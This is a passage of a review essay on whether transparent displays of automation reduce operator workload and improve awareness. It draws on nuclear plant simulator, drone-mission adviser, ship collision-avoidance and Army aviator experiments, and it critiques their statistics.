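In both experiments, the operators ran the plant themselves and dealt with upsets. With the ordinary displays, they had to work out from the plant's readings what the automatic devices were doing. The transparent displays showed each device's activity next to the equipment it affected, and a voice announced some of the devices' actions. Operators could also open extra screens to follow particular controllers and programs in detail.

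In both experiments, operators rated their tasks as less complex with the transparent displays. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary of the results, operators also responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more deviations in the plant, and more often achieved goals such as completing every step of a start-up sequence.

The evidence from the first experiment may be weaker than this suggests. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) appears to describe the same two experiments. The first showed no clear effect of the displays on how well operators and automation performed together. The researchers then identified changes that the design needed, and the second experiment showed a clear effect. Almost two decades later, Skraaning and Jamieson counted both experiments as support for transparency.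 A new analysis may have revealed benefits that the original missed, but it also gives researchers more freedom to choose which results to emphasise.

### One upset under both kinds of display

Suppose a pump draws 100 kg of water a second from a tank, and a controller adjusts an inlet valve to keep the tank's level steady. The outlet pipe starts to leak, losing another 15 kg a second. The controller opens the valve further until 115 kg a second flows in. The level stays steady, so an operator who watches only the level will not notice the leak.

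Later the leak grows to 30 kg a second. The valve is now fully open but can supply only 120 kg, so the tank loses

100 + 30 − 120 = 10 kg a second

If the tank holds 12,000 kg above the level at which a protection stops the pump, the pump will stop after 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes.

| Event | Ordinary display | Added by the transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Small leak | Normal level, valve further open than usual | A mark beside the valve showing that the controller is opening it |
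| Larger leak | Falling level, valve fully open | A sign that the controller has reached its limit |
| Pump stops | Low level, pump off | An announcement that a protection stopped the pump because the level was too low |

With the ordinary display, the operator has to remember how far open the valve usually is, notice the difference and work out that the controller caused it. When the pump stops, the operator has to consider whether the cause was a power failure, a mechanical fault, a colleague's command or an automatic protection, because each calls for a different response. The transparent display makes most of this work unnecessary.

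Displays of this kind save operators from guessing about the automation, but operators still have to diagnose the plant. This one does not identify the leak, so the operator has to notice that more water is entering the tank than the pump is taking out, and then find where the rest is going.

### Announcing the cause as well as the failure

The announcements in the first experiment covered only what had failed. In the example, a voice would say that the pump had stopped. This would help an operator looking at another screen but would not identify which of the four possible causes was responsible. In the second experiment, the announcements also explained why equipment had failed. Operators' SART ratings of their own situation awareness improved only in the second experiment.

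The results suggest that operators understand an upset better when they hear its cause, since they would otherwise have to work it out under time pressure. But Britt and colleagues' account suggests that the designers also made other changes between the experiments, which may explain part of the difference. An experiment that compared the two kinds of announcement on otherwise identical displays would isolate the effect of the announcements.

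The explanations may have made operators more confident without teaching them anything about the rest of the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure confidence in one's awareness more than awareness itself, and describe another study in which transparency improved scores on SAGAT's factual questions but not on SART. A SART score also rises when felt demand falls, but that is a less likely cause here because operators found the task less complex in both experiments and reported better awareness in only one.

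### Task complexity and workload

The evidence that transparency reduced workload in these experiments comes from the operators' ratings of task complexity. Van de Merwe and colleagues count these ratings as a measure of mental workload, but complexity and workload are not quite the same. Complexity describes only the task, such as how many things an operator must track and how they affect one another. An experienced crew may have more spare capacity during a complex fault that develops over three hours than during a simple job that must be done in 30 seconds.

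Licensed operators seem to distinguish workload from complexity. When 12 of them rated simulated scenarios on both NASA-TLX and a complexity questionnaire, statistical analysis showed that the two measured different things. The complexity ratings predicted the operators' performance better than the NASA-TLX ratings did.

In the leak example, the transparent display should reduce complexity by ruling out causes the operator would otherwise have to consider. It should usually reduce mental demand too. But an operator who spends less effort on diagnosis may spend more on checking other equipment, leaving total effort unchanged. The announcements also take some attention, especially if several arrive while the crew is talking. The ratings are therefore good evidence that the problems became easier to understand, but weaker evidence that the operators had more spare capacity. Response times on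 a side task would have helped show whether they did.

### An agent that starts up the whole plant

In the third experiment, from 2009, a software agent took over most of the operators' job. It carried out the procedures for bringing the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power and did some basic monitoring. Operators watched and stepped in when equipment failed. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the operators were not used to automation that actively controlled the whole plant.

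Two additional displays showed the agent's work, as described in slides that Jamieson presented in 2011, reproduced in *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011). One showed the agent's status and planned activities as circles, with details of the step in progress and any alarms. The other divided the start-up procedure into sectors so that operators could see how much was complete. When the agent encountered a problem, it held the plant in its current state until an operator dealt with the problem and pressed "Continue". In one example, the agent had paused because of a problem with the steam that seals the turbine.

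Without these displays, operators had to infer the agent's progress from the plant's readings. Even so, the displays made no difference to their workload, their situation awareness, their success in reaching goals or their ratings of their own performance. With the displays, operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its information less often.

The situation awareness result is not directly comparable with those from the earlier experiments. The researchers used the Process Overview Measure, which tests what operators know about recent changes in the plant, rather than SART's self-ratings.

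The cause of the worse detection is also uncertain. Jamieson's slides appear to compare working with and without the plant automation, in which case the agent itself might have been responsible. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe comparing work with and without the displays, with the agent running in both conditions. Their description is fuller than the slides, which are only brief notes, so the displays are the more likely cause.

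According to the slides, operators found that the design gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen, and it increased their trust in the automation. But they complained that the agent's strategy was unclear when it paused, which was when they had to act, and they wanted more control over the agent.

### Why the extra displays did not help

The location of the information may be one reason. A mark beside a valve lets an operator see the automation and the valve at a glance, but checking a separate screen takes time away from monitoring the plant's pressures and levels. Operators' workload did not change and they missed more deviations, as would be expected if they put in the same total effort but spent some of it on the new screens. They also made fewer checks.

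However, the earlier experiments also had separate screens for following controllers and programs in detail. Those screens may have done no harm because the most important information was already beside the equipment, so operators needed them less.

Skraaning and Jamieson instead emphasise the type of automation. They conclude that transparency seems to help with devices that control single components, but urge caution about assuming the same for agents. A controller's activity is easy to show because it might only be opening one valve to keep one level steady. An agent coordinates many pieces of equipment over a long procedure, and operators can learn little from a display of its current step about why it is taking that step or what it will do if something goes wrong.

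This explanation is plausible, but "more automation" is hard to define in a real control room. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to calculate how automated six scenarios from a 1998 Halden experiment had been, using counts and durations of automatic and manual activity. The answers varied so much between formulas that almost any classification could be justified. A rule that transparency works up to a certain degree of automation would therefore be hard to apply.

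The operators' role also changed, from running the plant to watching it. Bainbridge argued that people are poor at watching for rare events, and a passive operator may benefit little from information they have no immediate use for. But operators were equally passive with and without the agent's displays, so passivity alone cannot explain why they detected less with the displays. Passivity might have combined with the extra trust, since operators who saw steady progress through the start-up procedure may have felt less need to check the plant themselves.

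In this experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning also looked for more general signs that operators had lost track of what the plant was doing. They combined awareness and performance data with video, interviews and a process expert's judgements during the scenarios. They identified 17 probable cases, but after experts had studied these more closely, they concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. This counts against the idea that the operators had simply stopped paying attention.

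The type of fault in the simulated plant may matter as much as any of this. Britt and colleagues report that their operators faced malfunctions in the automation itself, whereas operators in the 2009 experiment were needed when the plant's equipment failed. A display of the automation's activity shows automation malfunctions directly, but it may show equipment failures only after the agent has detected them. In the leak example, the agent's display could show the start-up proceeding normally for as long as the controller kept the tank full, while the evidence of the leak was on another screen.

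The experiments changed all these things at once, so they cannot show which one made the difference. Researchers could isolate the effect of location by keeping the agent and the operators' job the same and presenting identical information either beside the equipment or on a separate screen. They would also need to retest operators after some weeks to see whether their detection recovers, because the agent and both displays were new to the crews, who may have needed time to learn when each was worth looking at.

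### How much weight the null results can bear

The clearest published challenge to the group's methods concerns a companion study of how much of a procedure to automate. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the claim that more automation makes routine work easier but leaves operators less aware of the situation and worse at handling failures. They argued that their results with expert operators did not support this claim.

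Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study was not a fair test. A valve in the plant failed, while the automated procedure system kept working. The study measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, and they could know that without knowing what the readings were. Operators also reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these opinions little weight.

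The reply also questioned whether eight crews in each condition were enough. If eight crews each work with and without a display, an ordinary t-test will detect a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation of the differences between each crew's two scores) only about 23% of the time. The same problem affects any experiment with few expert crews, although Wickens and colleagues were not writing about transparency. The 2009 experiment found no change in workload, but it could have missed a useful reduction or a troublesome increase.

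The worse detection is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the researchers did find a difference. That difference could still be due to chance, since they measured several outcomes, but the drop in checking makes a real effect more believable.

### Later work on hidden and visible automation

The group has since become more sceptical of transparency as a general rule. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), they reviewed tests of the US Army's three-level transparency model and found that the effects on workload were mostly weak or limited to some parts of the workload questionnaire. They also noted that engineers in other fields use "transparent" to mean the opposite, a system that works so smoothly that users do not notice it.

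Hiding automation in this sense could reduce workload too, since operators would have less to read and think about. Hiding it is safe only if the automation cannot fail in ways operators must deal with. Skraaning and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Boeing designed an automatic function called MCAS to work in the background, and it contributed to two fatal crashes. Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe (2022), in *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, call the accidents a catastrophic failure of transparency and draw lessons for nuclear power.

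Explaining an automated system's reasoning has not reliably helped either. Rajabiyazdi, a member of the same research group, gave 24 people a machine-learning system that advised them when equipment needed maintenance. Showing them the reasons for its output did not measurably improve how they relied on it or how effective they were. This does not contradict the Halden finding about causes. Telling an operator that a pump stopped because the tank was nearly empty gives them information about the plant, whereas explaining a recommendation mainly gives them information about the software. Rajabiyazdi also pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

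The Halden researchers now study failures that involve several systems at once. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes experiments in which single operators supervise a simulated small reactor while automatic systems counteract each other or mask a fault in the plant. The leak behind a steady water level is a simple example of a masked fault. The researchers plan to test ways of helping operators with such failures, which should give a better idea of whether a display can reveal a fault the automation has not detected.

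## Choosing drone missions with an automated adviser

The Halden experiments used a few real operators, whereas military researchers studying transparency have mostly given large numbers of students the same small decision over and over. Software recommends which of two uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, boats or ground vehicles) to send on a mission, and the student either accepts the recommendation or picks the alternative. In most of the recent experiments, the software recommends the wrong vehicle on roughly a fifth of missions.

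These experiments have large samples, so they are better able to detect small changes in workload. They also test the effect of explaining the advice. Rajabiyazdi's study of maintenance advice suggested that such explanations may do little good.

### One decision with four displays

Suppose the choice is between an aircraft and a boat. The factors are travel time, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and fuel use. Lower numbers are better, and each factor has a weight that depends on the mission. The right vehicle is the one that has lower numbers on the factors with the larger total weight. Symbols on a map mark hazards such as storms, which matter only if they lie on a vehicle's path.

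| | Weight | Aircraft | Boat | Better vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 40% | 20, plus 10 for a storm = 30 | 26 | Boat |
| Ease of detection | 40% | 50 | 44 | Boat |
| Fuel use | 20% | 30 | 35 | Aircraft |

The boat wins by 80% to 20%. But the software does not account for the storm, so it calculates a travel time of 20 for the aircraft. With that travel time, the aircraft wins by 60% to 40%, and the software recommends it.

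A student who is given only the advice and wants to check it has to find the relevant hazards, adjust the numbers, compare the vehicles three times and add up the weights. This is the same work as choosing without advice.

A display of the software's reasons also shows its final scores and labels the aircraft "better" on time and fuel. The student can see why the software recommends the aircraft, but still has to notice the storm and do the arithmetic to check whether the travel time of 20 is right.

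The next display also shows each hazard's predicted effect as a symbol and a number above the relevant bar on a graph. The storm is on the map but missing from the graph, so the student can spot the mistake without any arithmetic. If the software had included the storm but added only 4, the student would have to compare that number with the 10 on the map.

In a statement of uncertainty, the software might add that it is hard to predict how bad weather will affect the aircraft's speed. That would point the student to the number worth checking, the travel time. It would not help in this case, because software that has missed a storm cannot flag the storm's effect as uncertain.

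### The two founding experiments

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an early test of these ideas. The team included Chen and Procci, who had helped devise the three-level transparency scheme. Participants acted as operators directing several kinds of uncrewed vehicle, and chose between the software's Plan A and Plan B. Before each mission they monitored the vehicles and received four intelligence messages, only two of which were relevant.

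The simplest display gave just the plan. Another added the reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display added uncertainty, with faded wedges and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." Bhaskara gives the results for the two fuller displays and the improvement over the simplest one, from which its figures follow:

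| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing the adviser's reasons helped participants both accept good advice and reject bad advice. Showing its uncertainty as well made little difference to how often they accepted good advice, but they caught many more of its mistakes. Decision times and NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ between the displays.

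Participants therefore made better decisions in about the same time and with about the same effort. This result fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a fuller display might save enough work to offset the extra reading. It also fits the possibility that the display had no effect on workload, or an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

The third display showed uncertainty but no separate predictions. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) tested the two separately. Participants defended a base with a mixed team of vehicles. One display gave the plan and reasons, the next added how well each plan was likely to work, and the last added uncertainty. Participants used the advice more accurately as transparency increased, and their decision time and workload did not increase, according to a summary in *Transparency improves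 the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024).

An early report from the same team, which Bhaskara describes, is a little less favourable to showing uncertainty. Participants accepted good advice most often when the display included uncertainty, but they rated that display the least usable. Since all three displays gave reasons, the experiment cannot show whether giving reasons makes the work harder or easier.

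### Less time and higher stakes

Most of the later evidence comes from Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore, Isabella Gegoff and their colleagues at the University of Western Australia, working with Australia's defence research agency. Their task is similar to the aircraft-and-boat example. The low-transparency display shows the advice and a table whose row sizes indicate how much weight the software gives each item. The high-transparency display adds the software's scores and the effect of each hazard.

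In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, participants felt a higher workload and used the advice less accurately. High transparency improved accuracy overall, but it did not reduce the effects of the shorter limit or change workload. In another of the group's experiments, students had a second task to do at the same time, and transparency again made no difference to workload.

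Twelve seconds may be too short to use the extra information. In a version of the task with a one-minute limit, students took an average of 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision, even with the fullest display. Students with less time than that will often have to trust the software or guess.

Higher stakes also raised workload. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) used payments to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but were penalized for using it. On high-risk decisions they checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. The extra work evidently helped, and Loft and colleagues do not regard it as necessarily a problem.

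With the more transparent display, participants used the calculator less and no longer spent extra time on high-risk decisions. Yet their workload ratings did not fall, and their decisions were no more accurate. Perhaps reading the graph took about as much effort as using the calculator. The ratings may also have been too coarse to reflect the few checks that participants skipped.

### Less reliable advice

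In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) found that fuller displays lowered workload in an experiment with 193 students and other local people. The software was fully reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Participants also had to judge whether its information was accurate, because a small error in a score does not always lead to the wrong recommendation.

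Both displays gave the software's final scores, but only the fuller one showed how hazards had changed them. The average NASA-TLX workload score was 53.0 with the fuller display and 57.6 with the other. Given how much people varied, the true difference could plausibly be from about half a point to nine points. Correct decisions also took less time with the fuller display, 13.5 seconds compared with 18.0.

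The reliability of the advice had no significant effect on workload, which is surprising because people should have more to check when software is often wrong. But with the less detailed display, participants using the 65% reliable software were more likely to reject good advice or misjudge the information behind it. The more detailed display removed this disadvantage.

The fuller display did not help participants catch the rare mistakes of the more reliable software. With that display, they rejected 76% of the less reliable software's wrong recommendations but only 65% of the more reliable software's, probably because they had stopped looking so closely.

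Software can also show a confidence level with each recommendation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this with 131 students, half of whom saw each recommendation's confidence labelled as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told these students that "highly" meant the software was right 90% of the time and "somewhat" meant 60%. Every student used both a low- and a high-transparency display, and rated their workload from 1 to 10 after each mission.

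High transparency lowered workload slightly, whether or not the students saw the confidence labels. The labels had no overall effect on workload. Students found missions harder when the software was only somewhat confident and easier when it was highly confident, and these effects largely cancelled out. The effects on accuracy also largely cancelled out, because a less confident label led students to reject more bad advice but also more good advice.

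### Letting people choose

If extra information helps with hard decisions but hinders easy ones, people might do best by asking for it only when they need it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. Students chose the high-transparency display on 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other.

The students' habits varied widely around this average. Of the 88 students in the second experiment, 21 never asked for the fuller display and 12 asked for it every time. In an earlier study that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, participants requested extra information on 68% of trials, so the Australian figure is not a general measure of how much people want explanations.

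In the first experiment, 73 students rated each mission's difficulty before deciding which display to use. They tended to choose the fuller display for harder missions, which they rated 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for missions where they chose the simpler one. Telling them that a mistake would cost them more of their bonus made no significant difference. They seem to have wanted the information when they doubted their ability, and to have skipped it otherwise to save effort.

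Choosing may have been tiring. In the first experiment, students reported a higher workload when they could choose than when the computer chose for them, although the part with a choice had only half as many missions. Clicking cannot explain the difference, because they also had to click to confirm the computer's choice.

This increase did not appear in the second experiment. Students started each mission with the simpler display and could call up the fuller one at any time, so those who were coping did not have to decide anything about the display. That design seems better, but in both experiments, students who could choose their display were no more accurate than those with a fixed high-transparency display.

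### Partial explanations

The effect of a fuller display depends on what it replaces. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students no extra information, the software's final scores, or the scores with workings. Each student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. These are the averages over both halves:

| Extra information | NASA-TLX | Time for a correct decision |
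|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 14.2 seconds |
| Final scores | 59.3 | 19.9 seconds |
| Final scores and workings | 52.9 | 15.7 seconds |

Adding the workings to the scores lowered workload by 6.4 points, much as in the 2023 experiment. But students who saw both felt no less workload than students with no extra information, because the drop mostly reversed a rise caused by showing the scores alone.

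The aircraft-and-boat example suggests why. Final scores give a careful student something new to check but no quick way to check it, while showing the workings makes the check much easier. Gegoff and colleagues also credit the simple symbols in their graph, since other researchers have often used text. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe one experiment in which a wordier display raised NASA-TLX scores, mainly on the physical demand scale, perhaps because participants counted the extra reading as physical work.

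The comparison with no information is slightly biased against the fuller displays, because students who had extra information also had to say after each mission whether it was accurate, while the others looked at a blank screen for three seconds. Some of the rise from 51.3 to 59.3 may come from making that judgement. If so, the workings could have saved more effort than the table shows, because the students who saw them had to make the judgement too.

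This experiment is also one of the few in the series to test how adding the adviser affects workload. Recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89% and saved 1.3 seconds per correct decision but had no significant effect on workload. The students presumably still did much of the choosing themselves, like the operators in Ephrath's experiment.

### Why the combined analysis found a reduction

Tatasciore and colleagues combined the group's six experiments that compared high with low transparency, five of which could contribute workload ratings. In the combined analysis, high transparency significantly lowered workload, although several of the individual experiments had shown no difference.

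The individual experiments were large enough to detect a change in accuracy but often too small to detect one in workload. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that 73 students would give a 95% chance of detecting the usual accuracy benefit, which was 0.43 when the average change is divided by how much the change varies between people. By the same measure, the workload benefit in the 131-student experiment comes to only about 0.28. An experiment with 88 students would miss an effect of that size about one time in four, and one with 73 students would miss it about one time in three.

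Those odds are probably optimistic. The 0.28 comes from an experiment that found an effect, and estimates from such experiments tend to be too high, so the true effect may be smaller and harder to detect.

Pooling the experiments solves the problem. Suppose the true benefit is 0.15 and five experiments with 80 people each all estimate it exactly. Each estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.22, so zero would be within the margin. Pooling all 400 people would reduce the margin to about 0.10, and the benefit would be clear. The real analysis allowed for genuine differences between the experiments, which widens the margin somewhat.

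So the experiments without a significant effect do not necessarily contradict the pooled result. In the 88-student experiment, the test for any difference in workload between the displays gave p = 0.050, almost exactly the usual threshold, and Tatasciore and colleagues counted this as no effect.

The reduction is probably small. In the 131-student experiment, the fuller display lowered workload by between 0.16 and 0.20 of the spread in students' ratings, too little for most people to notice from one mission to the next. Pooling the experiments makes it more likely that the effect is real, but does not make it larger. All the experiments came from one group using nearly the same display, so the result may depend on that particular graph.

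The analysis is more trustworthy because the group included its own disappointing results. In both 2025 experiments, high transparency did not significantly improve students' overall ability to tell good advice from bad.

### What changed with practice

Students got better at the task within a single session. In the 88-student experiment, they worked through three blocks of 50 missions. In each block, they either used a different display or chose one themselves. In the last block, they accepted more of the good advice and made correct decisions faster than students who used the same displays in the first block.

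The benefit of high transparency also took time to appear. In the first block, students with the high- and low-transparency displays did equally well. By the third, those with the high-transparency display were faster and more accurate. The two groups were different students, about 29 in each, so the result needs repeating. But people plausibly must learn to read a graph before it can save them effort, and researchers who stopped after the first block could wrongly conclude that the graph is useless.

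Workload did not clearly change with practice. The statistical test that showed the improvement in speed and accuracy gave p = 0.053 for workload in this experiment and p = 0.13 in the 73-student experiment. There may have been a small change that neither experiment could establish.

The way students practised may also have mattered. In the 73-student experiment, the computer switched randomly between the two displays between missions. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that this kept students from settling into a routine, which agrees with Schneider and Shiffrin's finding about consistency.

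### Less work or less checking

Work can feel easier because a display makes checking quicker or because people check less. The same question arose with the Utah commuters. The drone experiments can do more to answer it because they record how often people accept bad advice.

Across the group's experiments, high transparency made students faster and better at telling good advice from bad, almost entirely because they accepted more good advice. They did not reject significantly more bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the software whether it was right or wrong. In a 2021 experiment led by Bhaskara, a fuller display made participants worse at catching mistakes.

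Some of the lower workload could therefore come from students seeing a detailed graph, assuming the software had been thorough, and agreeing with it. The drop in calculator use also suggests this. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because students who merely agreed more often would have accepted more bad advice along with the good, and would not have become better overall at telling the two apart. In the 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues counted an acceptance as correct only if the participant had also judged the information correctly, and the fuller display still raised the success rate from 88% to 94%.

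Mercado and colleagues found a large improvement in catching mistakes, which the Australian group has not reproduced. Unlike the Australian displays, Mercado's fullest display stated what the software was unsure about, such as the effect of fog, so users had something specific to check. The Australian confidence labels only gave students a reason to distrust the whole recommendation, so they rejected more advice, both right and wrong.

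### Students at a single screen

Nearly all the participants in the Australian experiments were students, with an average age of 20 to 25. They typically had 20 practice missions and some recorded instruction, in a session lasting two or two and a half hours, and were still improving when it ended. An experienced operator might gain less from the graph, because the map alone might show them which recommendations look suspicious, or might gain more, because they could read the graph faster.

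The task was also simpler than operating real uncrewed vehicles. Every mission offered two vehicles, had one right answer and ended within a minute, and students learned straight away whether they were correct. Real operators watch several things at once and may never find out whether the other vehicle would have done better. They may also be able to alter a plan, whereas the students could only accept it or take the alternative. Each new mission arrived as soon as the last one ended, so the experiments did not test the long quiet periods that worried Bainbridge.

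## Ship navigators and Army pilots given fuller displays

The students who chose drone missions usually had nothing else to do while they read the software's explanation. Two experiments with professionals help show how much having other tasks matters. In one, ship navigators also had only one task, working out what a collision-avoidance system was planning. In the other, Army pilots had to keep track of their automation while doing up to four other tasks at once.

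### How the ship's plan appeared on the radar

The shipping industry expects some future ships to avoid collisions automatically, with a supervisor in a control centre on shore who can take over. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret the information such a system would give its supervisor.

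The group had described its designs a year earlier in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*. The designs add up to three layers of information to an ordinary radar picture:

| Layer | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Decision | The ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, its current and next actions, and whether it intends to give way |
| Analysis | Colours marking the vessel on a collision course and any other that affects the manoeuvre, the type of encounter, where the ship is free to turn, and the factors behind its choice of speed |
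| Data | Labels for all the vessels the system has detected, and the state of its sensors |

In one example, the first layer shows that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard and give way. The second marks the oncoming vessel in red and another relevant vessel in orange. The designers put the decision first because they thought a supervisor wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision before asking the reason for the turn. They expected that showing everything at once would probably cause a high workload.

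The experiment had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. It used 16 traffic situations. The ship could turn in any direction in the simple ones, while something such as a buoy ruled out some manoeuvres in the complex ones.

### Better understanding that took longer

Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness and did not increase their workload, although the designers had worried about overload. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, summarizes the results similarly, reporting effects on awareness and task performance but none on workload.

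This result is more convincing because complex traffic did raise the navigators' workload, so the measure was sensitive enough to detect a harder situation. That sensitivity was in doubt in the Tesla roadworks study. The fuller displays could still have had a smaller effect that the experiment missed, but the result does not support the claim that transparency lowers workload.

The navigators also took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. That could mean more work in total, even if the work felt no more intense.

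Complex traffic made the navigators slower and less aware of the situation at every level of transparency, except that with the fuller displays they understood the system's reasoning as well as they did in simple traffic. This makes sense, because a navigator can easily guess why a ship in open water turns to starboard. When a ship slows down instead, a buoy may be blocking the turn, and a display that marks the blocked directions saves the navigator from having to work that out.

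The test itself may explain some of the improvement. If the comprehension questions were about the system's reasons, navigators who could see those reasons on the screen had an advantage. They might have been no better at noticing a bad decision. The situations in the group's designs had no technical failures or bad weather, and the ship was never on a collision course with more than one vessel. In the Australian drone experiments, a fuller display helped students accept good advice much more than it helped them reject bad advice, so understanding a plan and catching its mistakes may need separate tests.

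### Four tasks at once

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested transparency under much more pressure. They work at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, and their participants were 24 Army aviators with an average of 2,590 flying hours. The aviators used a computer test with four tasks that ran at the same time:

- pressing the right joystick button within five seconds when one of four lights came on;
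- listening for their call sign on the radio and tuning to the frequency they heard;
- using the joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target;
- switching pumps on and off to keep two draining fuel tanks near a set level.

They also had to rate their workload from 1 to 10 every 30 seconds.

Automation could take over any of the four tasks, and the researchers set it to perform about as well as a beginner, or slightly better. The system used a computer model to estimate how heavily each combination of tasks should load a person. If the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system selected the task whose removal would reduce the load most. If it fell below a lower limit, the system selected a task to hand back, to prevent underload.

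With voluntary handovers, the switch for the selected task changed colour, and the aviator decided whether to press it. With forced handovers, the system made the handover itself, and the aviator could not overrule it.

The opaque display had only these switches, in the lower left corner of the screen. The transparent display added a panel on the right that graphed the estimated workload over the past ten seconds and the next five, along with the limits that triggered a handover. The panel also let the aviators adjust, to some extent, how the system made its decisions, so the two displays differed in the control they gave as well as the information.

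"Opaque" is a rather strong word for a display that always showed the switches. It did not hide the automation the way Boeing hid MCAS on the 737 MAX. The transparent panel explained the automation's actions by showing aviators a model's estimate of how busy they were. It added nothing about the lights, the radio, the circle or the fuel.

Each aviator did a ten-minute run with each of the four combinations of display and handover, and the order varied between aviators. The researchers paused the runs to ask SAGAT questions, and gave the aviators the NASA-TLX and SART questionnaires afterwards.

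### The laboratory's reported results

A year earlier, the laboratory's review *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) had called transparency crucial, especially when control passes between pilot and machine. Vogl and colleagues therefore predicted that the transparent display would lower workload and improve situation awareness.

Vogl and colleagues reported the opposite in their summary: the transparent display raised workload (p = .002, η² = .35) and lowered comprehension and projection, the second and third levels of situation awareness (p = .005, η² = .29). Voluntary handovers preserved comprehension but had no reliable effect on workload. They concluded that the opaque display with voluntary handovers left aviators in the best overall state, with lower workload, better awareness and more trust in the automation.

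The statistic η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation in scores that a difference between conditions accounts for, here 35% and 29%. In an experiment where everyone tries every condition, that variation excludes stable differences between people, so a small effect that nearly everybody shows can produce a large η². The display accounted for 46% of the variation in scores on the lights task, for example, although the averages differed by only about two points out of 100.

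### Averages that contradict the summary

The report's own table of averages does not fit this account. In the table, Vogl and colleagues put a minus sign in front of scores on which a high number meant good performance, so that higher values would always mean higher workload. With the minus signs removed, the main averages are:

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
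|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload rating during the run (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score on the lights task | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The aviators did not report a higher workload with the transparent display. Their average NASA-TLX score was about 61 with either display (p = .765), and their ratings during the runs also hardly differed.

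When the researchers tested each of the ten measures in the workload analysis separately, only multitasking efficiency and the lights score differed significantly between the displays. Both were better with the transparent display, although the summary describes them as worse. Projection was also better with the transparent display, averaging 0.63 compared with 0.29 with the opaque one. Only comprehension agrees with the summary, as it was lower with the transparent display (0.70) than with the opaque one (0.78).

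The most likely explanation is that the researchers lost track of the minus signs. They derived the formula that best distinguished the two displays, and the opaque display scored higher on it. The formula gave a positive weight to multitasking efficiency, so they concluded that aviators multitasked better with the opaque display. But they had already reversed that measure, so a higher value meant worse multitasking. They seem to have made a similar mistake with projection, which had a negative weight in the formula for situation awareness, so a higher score for the opaque display implies poorer projection.

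Alternatively, the table may have the two displays the wrong way round. Swapping them would make the results for multitasking and projection match the summary, but the result for comprehension would no longer match.

The p-values in the summary do not show the direction of the differences between displays. Before running those tests, the researchers used principal component analysis, a method for summarising overlapping measures, to condense each group of ten measures into seven new scores. Whether a high score means more or less of something is arbitrary, so a difference between displays on the combined scores shows only that the display changed something. Finding out what changed requires going back to the original measures.

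Even without this problem, "raised workload" would be a doubtful description, because five of the ten measures in the workload analysis were scores for task performance, which can change while effort stays the same. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that transparency increases workload. It is somewhat better evidence that transparency can interfere with comprehension, though that effect depended on the type of handover.

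### Who decides when to hand over

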